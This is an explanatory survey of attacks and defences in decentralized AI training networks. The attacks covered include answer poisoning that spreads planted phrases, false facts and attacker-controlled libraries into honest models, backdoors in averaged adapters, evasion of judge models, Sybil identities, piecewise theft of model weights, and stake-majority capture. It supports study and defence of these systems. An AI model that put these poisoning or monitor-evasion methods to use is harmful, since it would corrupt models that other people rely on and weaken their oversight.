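Suppose four workers, one of them an attacker, each write three answers to a question. The attacker's three are all correct and all contain the same phrase, while three of the nine honest answers are correct. Half of the twelve answers are right, so each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The models learn to imitate the six right answers, and half of those contain the attacker's phrase, even though the attacker wrote only a quarter of all the answers. Once honest models start to repeat the phrase in correct answers, their own answers reinforce it too.

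*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested this on mathematics and programming problems with three honest models and one attacker, using 1.5-billion-parameter models. Within 20 rounds, the attacker could get its content into more than 60 percent of the honest models' answers. A meaningless phrase reached almost 100 percent within 40 rounds, and a false sum (2 + 2 = 5) levelled off at around 90 percent. Over half of the honest models' programs came to load an outside software library that an attacker could own. In another attack, correct but long-winded answers more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers, which would make the finished model expensive to run. Hiding the correct answers from the workers didn't help against either of the two attacks tested that way.

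An attack's effect depends on the attacker's share of the answers. Blagoev and colleagues note that two attackers among eight workers have the same effect as one among four. If every identity contributes equally, eight false identities against 24 honest workers recreate the conditions of the experiment. Fewer may be enough if workers choose their own questions, because the attacker then writes every answer in its groups. The false-sum attack lost little strength in that arrangement as the attacker's share fell. The phrase attack failed at very low shares when everyone answered the same questions.

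The researchers also tried two defences that examine answers one at a time and so need no honest majority. The one that needs less computation works only if all workers hold the same model. Each worker runs an incoming answer through its own copy and checks that every token (a word or part of a word) was among the 50 most likely at that point. This stopped the phrase and the outside library. It didn't stop the false sum, because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also didn't stop the long answers, because the model itself had written them.

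In the other defence, a separate 14-billion-parameter model, the judge, reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds anything wrong or malicious. It blocked the phrase and the outside library completely. The false sum spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it, and the long answers again got through. The judge also accepted only about 75 percent of a set of good, human-checked solutions. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96 percent of them but let through 37 percent of the answers containing the phrase. None of the attacks was designed to fool the judge, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

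Some networks check where an answer came from. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning run in which validators test whether untrusted workers computed their answers as instructed. They can check a random sample up to 100 times faster than a worker can generate it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check that an answer came from the current version of the model. Such checks should catch text that an attacker wrote by hand. But proof that the right model produced an answer doesn't by itself rule out that the worker generated many answers and submitted the one it liked best.

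Judging by behaviour may also help where workers exchange pieces of a model. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), 16 participants averaged small add-ons to a language model with their neighbours, and a single attacker's backdoor succeeded up to 78 percent of the time in the worst-affected honest model. In the paper's defence, each participant runs test prompts on an add-on and compares the results with those from its own before accepting it.

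### Collecting the whole model

An attacker may also want to steal the model. Some pipeline networks are meant to pay their contributors by charging for use of the finished model, which only works if nobody can take a copy. Each worker is given only one stage of the model, but it can leave, rejoin under a new identity, and get a different stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, also from Pluralis, calls this a piecewise Sybil attack.

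An attacker doesn't need much hardware to copy every stage of a model. If a machine gets a random stage each time it joins, it needs about 18 visits on average to have held all of 7 stages, or 130 visits for 32. A network could prevent this by sending every returning worker back to its old stage, but only if it recognised the worker. The copied stages go out of date while training continues, particularly early on, but they stay valid indefinitely once the model is finished and in use.

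The proposed remedy is to keep changing the pieces so that copies from different times don't work together. For example, a model might have two stages, where the first multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 0.5, so the output is 3 times the input. The network picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages now multiply by 12 and 0.25, and the output is unchanged. But someone who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets 1.5 times the input.

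In a real model, the random number is a large random matrix $T$. One stage multiplies its weights by $T$, the next multiplies its weights by the inverse $T^{-1}$, and both then delete the matrix. Changing the matrix every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to response time and 10 percent to memory use in a model with a billion parameters. The model's predictions were practically the same after 10,000 changes. When the researchers combined mismatched layers, the result was no better than an untrained model, and repairing it took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train from scratch.

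Workers at a boundary briefly know the latest matrix there, so they can still match pieces from one period to the next. In models with the usual transformer design, a thief therefore has to obtain every stage within three consecutive periods. The paper gives formulas for the chances, assuming that nodes (the machines doing the computing) get new random places every period. For a model with 32 stages and ten copies of each, they work out as follows:

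| Attacker's share of nodes | Has held every stage after 1,000 periods | Holds every stage within a given three periods | Holds every stage at one moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1% | almost certain | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10% | almost certain | 25% | about 1 in 900,000 |
| 20% | almost certain | 96% | 2.6% |

Without the changing matrices, the first column of chances applies, and even a tiny attacker succeeds. With them, the second column applies, and an attacker has almost no chance with 1 percent of the nodes but quite a good one with 10 percent. The paper's design therefore makes newcomers wait two periods before they get a place, so that nobody can switch stages fast enough. The attacker's chances then move toward those in the last column. An attacker with a fifth of the nodes would still have a more than 90 percent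 chance of succeeding after 100 random reassignments, though the network can slow it down by keeping workers in place and giving priority to those who have waited longest.

On these figures, the honest majority that *Unextractable Protocol Models* assumes isn't nearly enough. The paper tests its scheme only in simulations on a single machine. It acknowledges that if the scheme works as intended, nobody can assemble the weights, so nobody can inspect them for dangerous behaviour or shut the model down. The scheme also doesn't keep the training data private. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) presents an attack that recovers private training text from the activations passing through a stage.

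The figures in the table count nodes rather than keys, because the paper requires every participant to prove that it has at least one machine that can run a stage. Without that proof, an attacker facing 320 honest nodes could reach a fifth of the total by registering 80 keys.

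## Can proof of compute stand in for identity?

A network that can't count people can instead require each identity to provide proof of compute, which is evidence that others can check, showing that the identity has carried out a given amount of computation. Identities without this proof get no influence, so an attacker gains nothing by generating more keys than its hardware can support. The honest-majority assumption then requires honest participants to supply more than half of the network's computing power.

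Proof of compute can come from a puzzle unrelated to the model. The solutions are easy to check, but hardware solving puzzles isn't training the model. A network can instead check the training itself, which wastes less compute but is much harder.

### Puzzles unrelated to training

One machine can pass a single entry test many times over, so Li, Mittal and colleagues (2012), in *SybilControl*, made the members of a peer-to-peer network keep solving puzzles for as long as they stay:

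1. Every node regularly sends its neighbours a number, its challenge.
2. Each node hashes the challenges it has received, together with its own previous one, into a new challenge and passes that on. After enough hops, every node's challenge depends on everybody else's.
3. Each node uses its latest challenge to set itself a puzzle and solves it.
4. Before node A relies on node B, B has to show its latest solution. A checks that one of its own recent challenges went into it, so B can't have solved the puzzle long ago.

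Honest nodes ignore any identity without a recent puzzle solution, so an attacker can keep only as many identities as it can solve puzzles for. In simulations of a network for storing and finding data, more than 99 percent of lookups succeeded even when the attacker had 20 percent of the computing power.

Li and colleagues point out that the slowest user must be able to solve one puzzle in the time allowed. A machine ten times as fast can then support ten identities.

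Gonka, a live network that rents out computing power for AI, uses a puzzle that resembles AI work. According to a press release on TechBullion, participants run large transformer models with random weights during short "sprints" and receive votes in proportion to how much of their work others have verified. The output is useless, but the test measures how fast a machine does the kind of calculation the network sells. Proportional votes are split-neutral, so dividing a machine among several identities gains its owner nothing. Gonka's main business so far is inference, meaning running finished models for customers. Matveeva (2026), one of Gonka's creators, calls training "the open frontier" in the presentation *A Decentralized Network for High Efficiency AI Compute*.

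### A delay for every update

*Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, by Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, presents SyDeLP, a 2025 protocol that attaches a puzzle to every model update. Workers train on private data, so nobody else can repeat their calculations. The puzzle therefore has to be separate from the training.

They use a verifiable delay function, a calculation made of many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Squaring a number a million times in a row is an example. A thousand processors can't finish it any sooner than one, but a short proof lets others check the answer quickly. A round goes as follows:

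1. A worker downloads the current model, trains it on its own data and signs the result.
2. It runs the delay function on its public key, the signature and a hash of the latest block in the network's blockchain. Including the key stops one solution from serving two identities, and including the hash stops anyone from starting early.
3. Validators discard updates that arrive late or lack a valid proof. They apply Multi-Krum to the rest and average the updates it selects.
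4. Each selected worker's score rises by one, and the score of every other worker falls by one, though never below zero.

A higher score makes the next puzzle shorter, so that honest workers don't pay the full price forever. The number of steps is

$$D\left(\frac{T-\alpha}{T-1}\right)^{\Phi}$$

where $D$ is the starting difficulty, $T$ is the number of rounds in the whole run, $\Phi$ is the worker's score, and $\alpha$ is a setting of at least 1. With $T = 100$ and $\alpha = 2$, each point shortens the puzzle by about 1 percent. A worker selected every time does 60 percent of the original puzzle after 50 rounds and 37 percent in the last round.

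The discount also helps a patient attacker. Suppose it can solve $P$ full puzzles per round. It starts with $P$ identities, sends honest updates, and uses the time that the discounts free up to add more identities. The formula limits this growth to $P(\alpha-1)/(T-1)$ new identities per round, so that the attacker ends the run with $\alpha P$. If the aggregation rule tolerates $\beta$ attackers, the network is safe as long as

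$$\alpha P \le \beta$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 40$, $P$ may be at most 20. Such an attacker starts with 20 identities, adds about one every five rounds, and has 40 at the end. A larger $\alpha$ makes the puzzles easier for honest workers but lowers the limit on the attacker:

| $\alpha$ | Last puzzle of a worker selected every time | Largest safe $P$ for $\beta = 40$ | As a share of puzzle-solving power, against 60 honest workers with capacity for one each |
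|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40 | 40% |
| 2 | 37% | 20 | 25% |
| 4 | 5% | 10 | 14% |

A delay function prevents an attacker from using many processors to solve one puzzle faster, but the attacker can still run a different puzzle on each processor. Large graphics cards also give little advantage, so the network measures access to ordinary processors, which are cheap. At the rental prices SENTINEL gives for verifiers and workers, 24 false identities would cost $3.60 an hour even if each needed its own machine, compared with $29 an hour for 24 training workers.

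Mosqueda González and colleagues tested SyDeLP by having 100 nodes, 33 of them malicious, train a model to recognise spam text messages. The attackers sent random updates, reversed the signs of their updates or trained on flipped labels. Each attack had two versions, one in which all false identities sent the same update and one in which they sent different updates. SyDeLP generally did about as well as training without attackers, and it withstood more of the attacks than SybilWall or another earlier defence. But when the false identities trained on flipped labels and sent different updates, all three defences failed, with F1 scores close to zero.

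This failure contradicts an assumption behind the bound on $P$, which is that the aggregation rule catches the attackers whenever there are no more than $\beta$ of them. In this test the rule failed with 33 attackers, below the limit of 40. If Multi-Krum selects poisoned updates, their senders also get shorter puzzles.

The number of attackers was fixed in every test, so the experiments measured how well Multi-Krum works against 33 attackers. They did not test whether the puzzles would have kept that number down. Mosqueda González and colleagues left the blockchain and the patient attack for future work.

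### Proving that the training took place

The work a network most needs to verify is the training itself. The 2021 paper *Proof-of-Learning* proposed a way for a trainer to show that it did the computation that produced a particular model. The trainer saves the model at regular intervals, then hands over the saved versions, the training data and a list of the examples used in each interval. A verifier can rerun some of the intervals and check that each one ends close to the recorded result. The paper counts a forged proof as dishonest if producing it takes less computation than the real training did.

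Later papers found such forgeries. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) constructed training examples that make a false history look plausible. In most of its settings, these forgeries took less computation and came closer to the recorded results than earlier ones. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that the code for an earlier attack took more than 20 times as long as computing a gradient, but it also presented attacks that need less computation.

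*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes that attackers are rational and cheat only when it pays. That is reasonable for people who farm rewards, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to lose money on it.

Many blockchain designs check only how well the trained model scores on test data, according to *SEDULity* (2025). A good score is weak evidence of computation, since a copied model scores as well as the original. Trainers who compete for a reward also duplicate each other's work.

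A training network can avoid some of these problems because it doesn't have to accept a history the trainer wrote. In BTARD, validators recompute gradients for batches the network assigned, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and one gradient can't serve two identities. This kind of check suits a language model trained on public text, but it can't be used with hospitals that refuse to share their records.

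Even this simple check has a technical problem, which is that different graphics cards give slightly different answers to the same calculation. They add numbers in different orders and round at different points. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with four products:

$$65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001 - 65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001$$

Different GPUs can return different answers to the same calculation. For a sum whose exact answer is 0.002, Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0 because it loses the small numbers when it adds them to the large ones. BTARD compares hashes of gradients, and a difference in the last digit changes the whole hash, so an honest volunteer could fail the check because the validator owns a different card. Gorbunov and colleagues' language-model tests with 16 machines avoided this problem because every machine had the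 same type of card. Accepting answers that are close would help honest volunteers with different cards pass, but it would also give forgers some room to submit false gradients.

Hawkeye reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia cards on an ordinary processor. It matched their results bit for bit when multiplying 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, and a verifier using it needs to know only which card did the original work. Ordinary processors are much slower at this than graphics cards, so a network could realistically check only a small sample. Two of Hawkeye's four developers work at Pearl Research Labs, whose blockchain depends on verified matrix multiplication.

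In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to reduce the overhead of checking a whole training run. The trainer records a compact fingerprint of the model, the data and the optimizer's internal state at every step, and the system replays randomly chosen steps. With a model of about 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19 percent. The fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer and certifies the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program, but an attacker in an open network would own the computer and could spend unlimited time trying to do so.

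Zero-knowledge proofs let one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, and they don't need a trusted program. Liu and Sharma consider existing versions too slow for training, and cite one that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a 10-billion-parameter model would need up to 17 minutes per update. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) keeps its proofs short by certifying properties of a finished model without repeating the training. That could help a customer or an auditor, but it doesn't establish how much work each contributor did.

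For now, recomputing a random sample of assigned work is the most practical way to verify training in an open network. It requires public data, reproducible arithmetic and validators who really do the checks.

### Probation in BTARD

The basic version of BTARD works with a fixed list of workers. Gorbunov and colleagues add a probation system for newcomers:

1. A newcomer starts with an empty public record. It computes gradients for its assigned batches and publishes a signed hash of each, but the others leave its gradients out of the average. It can't validate anyone or help with the averaging.
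2. Randomly chosen validators recompute some of its gradients. If one is wrong, the network bans the newcomer.
3. After $T$ approved entries (here $T$ is a setting, and no longer the number of rounds), the newcomer becomes trusted and its gradients start to count.
4. It has to keep publishing a hash at every step. One missing or incorrect hash leads to a ban.

Suppose an attacker has one machine and wants two identities. At each step, the machine can do the work for only one of them, so it computes a gradient for the first with probability $p$ and for the second with probability $1-p$, and makes up the other hash. Each identity has to pass $T$ checks, so the expected number that become trusted is

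$$p^T + (1-p)^T$$

If the machine spends all its time on one identity, this equals 1. If it divides its time equally and $T = 10$, the result is 0.002. An attacker that wants as many trusted identities as possible should therefore run one per machine.

The attacker may care more about a brief majority than about the average. Gorbunov and colleagues calculate that $m$ identities sharing one machine equally all become trusted with probability $m^{-Tm}$. For two identities and $T = 10$, that is about one in a million. The table also shows how long probation lasts in a network of 100 workers with ten validators per step, if a fifth of the validators are malicious and only checks by honest ones count:

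| $T$ | Expected trusted identities from one machine split in half | Chance that both become trusted | Average probation, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6% | 25 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.1% | 62.5 |
| 10 | 0.002 | about 1 in a million | 125 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | about 1 in a trillion | 250 |

An attacker can improve on these odds by taking its identities in turn. It devotes its machine to the first until that identity is trusted, then moves the machine to the second and publishes made-up hashes for the first. Honest validators are equally likely to check either identity. To have both trusted at once, the attacker needs the second to receive ten checks before the first receives any. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024. If the attempt fails, the attacker loses the first identity but keeps the second, so it can try again. An attacker with nearly half of the computing power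 needs only a few such successes at the same time. Raising $T$ to 20 brings the chance back to about one in a million.

Dishonest validators weaken probation further. When one of an attacker's identities is chosen as a validator, the attacker can approve the target without computing anything and use the machine for another identity. With ten validators among 100 workers, each worker spends a tenth of its time validating, so nine of the attacker's machines can support ten identities. The attacker then needs about 47 percent of the computing power to control half the identities.

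An attacker's validators can also approve the attacker's own new identities. If the attacker runs a fifth of the validators, an identity that does only half of its work passes the average check with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Its chance of passing all ten of ten checks rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

The network also limits the number of newcomers on probation at once to half the number of trusted workers. Without this cap, an attacker could add so many idle identities that the validators rarely checked any one of them. Other newcomers wait in a queue, which an attacker can fill if joining it requires nothing. With 100 participants, a third of them on probation, the honest validators in the example would remove two to three idle identities per step. An honest newcomer queued behind 10,000 such identities would wait close to 4,000 steps.

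### Coming back after a ban

A banned attacker that returns under a new key has to go through probation again. With $n$ workers, $k$ validators per step and a dishonest fraction $\delta$ among them, that takes on average

$$\frac{T\,n}{k(1-\delta)}$$

steps of honest work. For $n = 100$, $k = 10$, $T = 10$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the answer is 125 steps. Once trusted, an identity that misbehaves at every step lasts about 12.5 steps before an honest validator checks it. It can therefore attack for roughly one step in eleven, or one in $T+1$ for other settings.

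Gorbunov and colleagues recommend making the probation period $T$ long enough for the model to recover and make some progress before banned attackers return. In their main setups, a probation of 10 percent of the training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. With about 20 percent of workers malicious, 1 percent was enough.

These recovery times come from tests with a fixed list of workers, including the image-classification tests with 7 of 16 workers malicious. Gorbunov and colleagues also pretrained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines with seven attackers and one validator. Some attacks raised the error considerably, but the model recovered much faster than it could have been retrained to the same point from scratch. In a larger test with 31 of 64 machines malicious, BTARD banned all 31 within 150 steps, and the model returned to its original course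 after about 150 steps.

Nobody joined midway through any of these tests, so the results show how well validation and bans work, but not how well probation does. Gorbunov and colleagues call their defence against false identities a heuristic, and their convergence proofs cover only a fixed set of attackers.

### The cost when nobody attacks

Proof of compute uses up some of honest participants' computing power in every round. When two of its 16 workers act as validators, BTARD spends an eighth of its computing power on checks. Even an honest newcomer's gradients go unused throughout its probation. If the proof is a separate puzzle, solving it does nothing to improve the model.

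Proof of useful work is meant to avoid the waste by building the puzzle from computation that somebody needs anyway. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in AI computing, and *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, 2025) shows how to turn it into a puzzle with very little extra computation. Participants choose the matrices themselves, so in principle they can earn rewards with the multiplications they already do for training.

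Pearl, a blockchain that uses this method, went live in 2026. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, estimates that its network had the computing power of 320,000 consumer graphics cards and used 112 megawatts, without producing any useful AI computation. Pearl checks that a participant multiplied the matrices correctly, but not where the matrices came from. Basu wrote a program that multiplies random numbers, and a group of Pearl miners who pool their work accepted 44 of the program's results. The most common mining program appeared to contain no code for running AI models.

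Looking for suspicious matrices wouldn't fix this. A statistical test can distinguish the numbers in a real neural network, which cluster around zero, from evenly spread random numbers, but a miner can just as easily draw random numbers that cluster around zero.

Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* reports that the cloud company Together AI uses mining income to subsidise a discounted model. Basu answers that the company runs that model on its own hardware and that the miners he measured did none of the work.

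Requiring participants to multiply random matrices works well for keeping out false identities because the task takes real hardware, but the computation is still wasted and doesn't show that anyone helped train a model.

A network could try to reward only work that a customer has paid for. *Proof of Demand Is Not Proof of Work* (Demirel, 2026) proves that this fails when identities are free. An attacker can pose as both customer and worker and pay itself, so the payments add nothing to the cost of an attack. Demirel's remedy is to destroy part of every payment, which imposes a cost on attackers but also on honest customers.

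### Renting a majority

An attacker can rent the hardware it needs. Basu found that the median price of an RTX 3090, an older consumer card, was $0.34 an hour on the rental site vast.ai at the end of May 2026. If that card is as fast as the honest workers' machines, an attacker can outnumber 24 honest workers by renting 25 cards for $8.50 an hour.

BTARD's limit on newcomers slows such an attack. With 24 trusted workers, only 12 newcomers can be on probation at once. When they become trusted, the limit rises to 18, which is enough for the other 13. The attacker therefore needs two probation periods. If each lasts 10 percent of a 40-day run, renting all 25 cards for both periods costs about $1,600. That is far more than a few dollars for phone numbers, but many attackers could afford it. Checks on training also don't stop the attacker from behaving perfectly until it has a majority, and it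 has to pay rent only until it achieves its goal.

Larger networks are harder to outnumber. Matching the Agora run's 330 contributors with the same type of card would cost about $112 an hour, or $108,000 for all 40 days. An attacker might also have trouble finding enough cards. Basu estimates that vast.ai had roughly 2,000 cheap machines, and that the share in use rose from 57 to 94 percent after Pearl's mining software came out. The number available fell from about 860 to about 120. Rents for cheap cards rose by 38 percent, of which Basu attributes 23 percentage points to Pearl.

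Data-centre hardware makes the comparison less favourable to volunteers. By Basu's figures, an H100 earns about eight times as much from Pearl's puzzle as an RTX 3090, so 40 H100s, which fit in five standard eight-card servers, could match 330 consumer cards. A company with a few thousand H100s could outweigh the whole volunteer network many times over, so assuming an honest majority of compute is risky if such a company might attack.

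Networks that pay for computation can attract more of it. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, argues that the cost of a majority attack stays tied to the reward the network pays, even when the work is useful. Miners keep joining until their costs roughly equal their income, and an attacker has to match what they spend. Basu estimated that Pearl was close to that point, with $1.63 million a day in rewards and $1.54 million in costs. An attacker would have to spend about $1.5 million a day to outcompute Pearl's miners, if it could find the hardware at those prices. A training run that relies on volunteers pays no such rewards, so its protection depends on how much hardware people donate.

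If an attacker rents hardware, the network also has nothing to confiscate after an attack. Gonka partly addresses this by asking for a deposit. According to its documentation, computation alone activates only 20 percent of a participant's voting weight, and the participant has to lock up the network's tokens to activate the other 80 percent. If all honest participants lock up tokens, an attacker who locks up none needs five times their combined computing power to match their votes.

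### People with weak machines

When influence is proportional to computation, people with ordinary computers have very little influence. Basu ran Pearl's puzzle on several kinds of hardware. An AMD MI300X, a data-centre card, was about 490 times as fast as an Apple M2 computer and more than 8,000 times as fast as an eight-core server processor. Under this rule, 490 people who each contribute an M2 would have about as much say as one person who rents an MI300X for $2 an hour.

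If each identity gets an equal vote for doing a fixed amount of work, a fast machine can still earn several votes by doing the work for several identities. If a round is just long enough for an RTX 3090 to do the work once, an H100 can do it for eight identities, assuming its advantage is the same as in Pearl's puzzle. Lengthening the round to admit slower machines would let the H100 support even more identities.

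The rules can also exclude people whose machines are fast enough but whose connections are unreliable. BTARD bans a worker that misses a single hash, so a volunteer whose connection drops for one step has to repeat probation, as a banned attacker would. The Agora run had 607 departures in 40 days, and under this rule every worker that returned would have had to repeat probation before its work counted.

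## Does weighting votes by stake restore an honest majority?

Stake weighting counts each participant's vote in proportion to the tokens it has locked up, plus any that others delegate to it. Extra identities bring no extra votes, because the blockchain records who holds what and can't credit the same token to two accounts at once. Because of these records, the network also doesn't have to test anyone's hardware. But an honest majority now requires honest people to control most of the tokens, and a rich enough buyer can buy enough to end that majority.

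### One account or fifty

Suppose honest holders own 300 tokens, with 200 in one account and 10 in each of ten others, and an attacker owns 100. If votes are proportional to tokens, the attacker has a quarter of the votes with all 100 tokens in one account, and still a quarter with 2 tokens in each of fifty accounts. Proportional voting is therefore split-neutral. Caps and square-root votes again reward splitting:

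| Votes of an account | Attacker's share with one account | With fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to its tokens | 25% | 25% |
| Proportional, but capped at 10 tokens | 8% | 48% |
| Square root of its tokens | 18% | 61% |

The cap strips the honest holder with 200 tokens of most of their votes, while the attacker avoids it completely. With square-root votes, the attacker gets a majority of the votes with a quarter of the tokens.

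Bittensor penalizes splitting stake into very small amounts. According to Bittensor's *Validating*, stake worth less than about 1,000 tokens counts as zero, so someone who divided 10,000 tokens evenly among fifty accounts would lose every vote. The threshold also gives small holders a reason to pool their tokens by delegating them to a large validator.

### How Yuma Consensus counts votes

In a training network, stake usually weights the validators' opinions of the workers, and doesn't directly weight the workers' updates. Bittensor combines those opinions with a procedure called Yuma Consensus, which decides how much each worker earns. (In the 2025 run of Lidin and colleagues, the validator with the most stake chose alone whose updates counted.) As Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* and Bittensor's *Emissions* describe it, the chain does the following, by default every 72 minutes:

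1. It collects each validator's scores for the workers and rescales them so that every validator's scores add up to 1.
2. For each worker, it finds the consensus score. This is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, meaning that they gave the worker that score or a higher one.
3. It cuts every score above the consensus down to the consensus, but doesn't raise the lower ones.
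4. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's share of the stake, adds up the results for each worker, and divides the workers' pay in proportion to these totals.
5. It pays validators for having supported the workers that end up well paid. A running average smooths this support over time, with the newest round counting for 10 percent.

Step 4 gives worker $j$ the total

$$R_j = \sum_i S_i \min\left(W_{ij}, \overline{W}_j\right)$$

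where $S_i$ is validator $i$'s share of the stake, $W_{ij}$ is its score for the worker, and $\overline{W}_j$ is the consensus score.

Suppose workers A and B are honest and worker C belongs to an attacker who also runs validators. The honest validators all agree, and the attacker's validators give everything to C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest validators' scores | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
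| Attacker's scores | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of pay if the attacker has 30% of the stake, without clipping | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Same, with clipping | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Share of pay if the attacker has 60% of the stake, with clipping | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With 30 percent of the stake, the attacker can't get its score of 1 for C accepted. The highest score with enough support is 0.1, so the chain cuts the 1 to 0.1. C still earns slightly more than the 10 percent it deserves, because the attacker's zeros lower the totals of A and B. This scoring also leaves the attacker's validators with only about 4 percent of the validators' pay, although they hold 30 percent of the stake.

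With 60 percent of the stake, the attacker sets the consensus. Its zeros for A and B are now the highest scores that half of the stake supports, so the chain cuts the honest validators' scores of 0.5 and 0.4 to zero. C then receives all of the workers' pay. Once the running averages adjust, the penalty meant for dishonest validators leaves the honest ones with about 6 percent of the validators' pay, although they hold 40 percent of the stake.

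Changing the required level of support wouldn't help. If a score needed 60 percent of the stake behind it, an attacker with 41 percent could keep every honest worker's consensus score at zero by withholding support. If it needed only 40 percent, an attacker with 40 percent could push through any score. One half balances these dangers and is the default value of Bittensor's *kappa*.

An attacker that starts with less than half the stake may also be able to reach a majority by staking what it earns. Honest validators never agree perfectly in practice, and the more their scores vary, the easier it is to hide an inflated one. Bittensor simulated such attacks on networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators. When the typical variation was 40 percent of the average score, an attacker with 40 percent of the stake could gain a majority over time if its workers did at least 30 percent of the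 useful work. Bittensor says that real variation is usually between 20 and 40 percent, so an attacker that also does some useful work may be able to gain a majority over time without buying one outright.

### When an honest majority is wrong

Yuma Consensus compares validators only with each other. Suppose four workers send updates that improve the model equally, but the fourth update also plants a backdoor. Ten honest validators hold equal stake. Nine run the usual test of average error and give each worker a weight of 0.25. The tenth finds the backdoor, so it gives the fourth worker 0 and the others 1/3 each.

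The chain cuts each of those thirds to 0.25, and the fourth worker's share of the pay falls only from 25 to 23 percent. If this continues, the tenth validator earns about 23 percent less than if it had missed the backdoor. The payment rule can therefore discourage careful checking even when honest validators hold all of the stake, as they do in this example.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their system remains vulnerable to workers whose malicious behaviour the scoring doesn't detect. Adding validators may not help much if they all run the same test. On Bittensor, a subnet's owner can force validators to update to new scoring code, so a mistake in that code can affect all of them at once.

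Scores become public after each round, so a validator can skip testing and copy the previous consensus. Because the rule rewards agreement, copiers used to earn more per token than the validators they copied. If eight of ten validators with equal stake copy the previous consensus, a worker that has just turned malicious keeps its old consensus score, even if the other two validators notice at once and give it zero.

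To counter copying, Bittensor lets validators encrypt their scores so that copiers see only old ones. Copying an old ranking costs money if the ranking has since changed, but it still pays if the workers' performance hardly changes. Each subnet can switch the encryption on or off.

### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how unevenly stake was spread across Bittensor's 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. Both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held enough stake for a 51 percent majority.

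These percentages partly reflect how many wallets belonged to workers, who don't vote. Of the 121,567 wallets in the data, 106,839 had acted as workers at some point. Among validators alone, the richest 1 percent held 66 percent of the stake in the median subnet. Lui and Sun also report a concentration index, the sum of everyone's squared shares. Its median for validators was 0.06, the same as for about 17 validators with equal stakes. Nine of those 17 would hold a majority, and with unequal stakes fewer could be enough. The true concentration could be higher, because one owner may have several wallets.

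Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. A new training network might therefore be at its most vulnerable just when it starts.

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, so that the richest 12 percent of wallets all have equal weight. By their calculation, a majority would then require about 20 percent of wallets instead of 1 to 2 percent. But splitting stake across wallets defeats this cap too. At Bittensor's floor price, a holder with ten times the cap can register the nine extra wallets it needs for 0.0045 TAO.

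Bittensor changed how it counts stake in February 2025, just after Lui and Sun's data end. Each subnet now has its own token. A validator's voting weight in a subnet equals its stake in that subnet's token plus 0.18 times the TAO it has staked on "root", a shared pool that counts in every subnet.

Large holders are still prominent under the new rules. Gaspar (2026) reports in *State of Bittensor* that in many subnets the top 20 to 50 holders own most of the circulating tokens. Gaspar owns a data service for Bittensor investors and says he benefits from interest in the network. On root, which held about half of all TAO in May 2026, the second-largest validator was the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, presumably staking mostly its customers' tokens. In *Root Reborn* (2026), which announced a July 2026 upgrade, Bittensor's developers wrote that on root "stake gravitates to size, and size compounds".

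Default settings concentrate votes further. According to the user guide for the same upgrade, Bittensor's *Root Reborn*, a validator that registers on root automatically passes its votes in each subnet to that subnet's owner unless it opts out first. In a training subnet, the owner is normally the team that runs the training, so token holders may be giving their votes to a team they never chose.

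Stake is also concentrated on other networks. On Solana, a large general-purpose blockchain, about 20 validator identities held more than a third of the stake in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fidelity research reported in EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026). A third is enough to block agreement in many voting protocols.

### What a majority costs

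At the July 2026 price of $188.70 per TAO, registering 25 keys at Bittensor's floor price cost $2.36. If every key had one vote, those keys would outnumber 24 honest participants. Under stake weighting, the same 25 keys have no votes if no tokens are staked to them.

A majority of stake costs millions of dollars. An attacker would buy subnet tokens rather than TAO, because one subnet token, at an average price of about $1.92 implied by the July figures, carries as many votes in its subnet as 5.6 TAO, which cost $1,048. All subnet tokens together were worth $670 million, an average of about $5.2 million for each of the 128 subnets, or roughly 2.7 million tokens per subnet at the average price.

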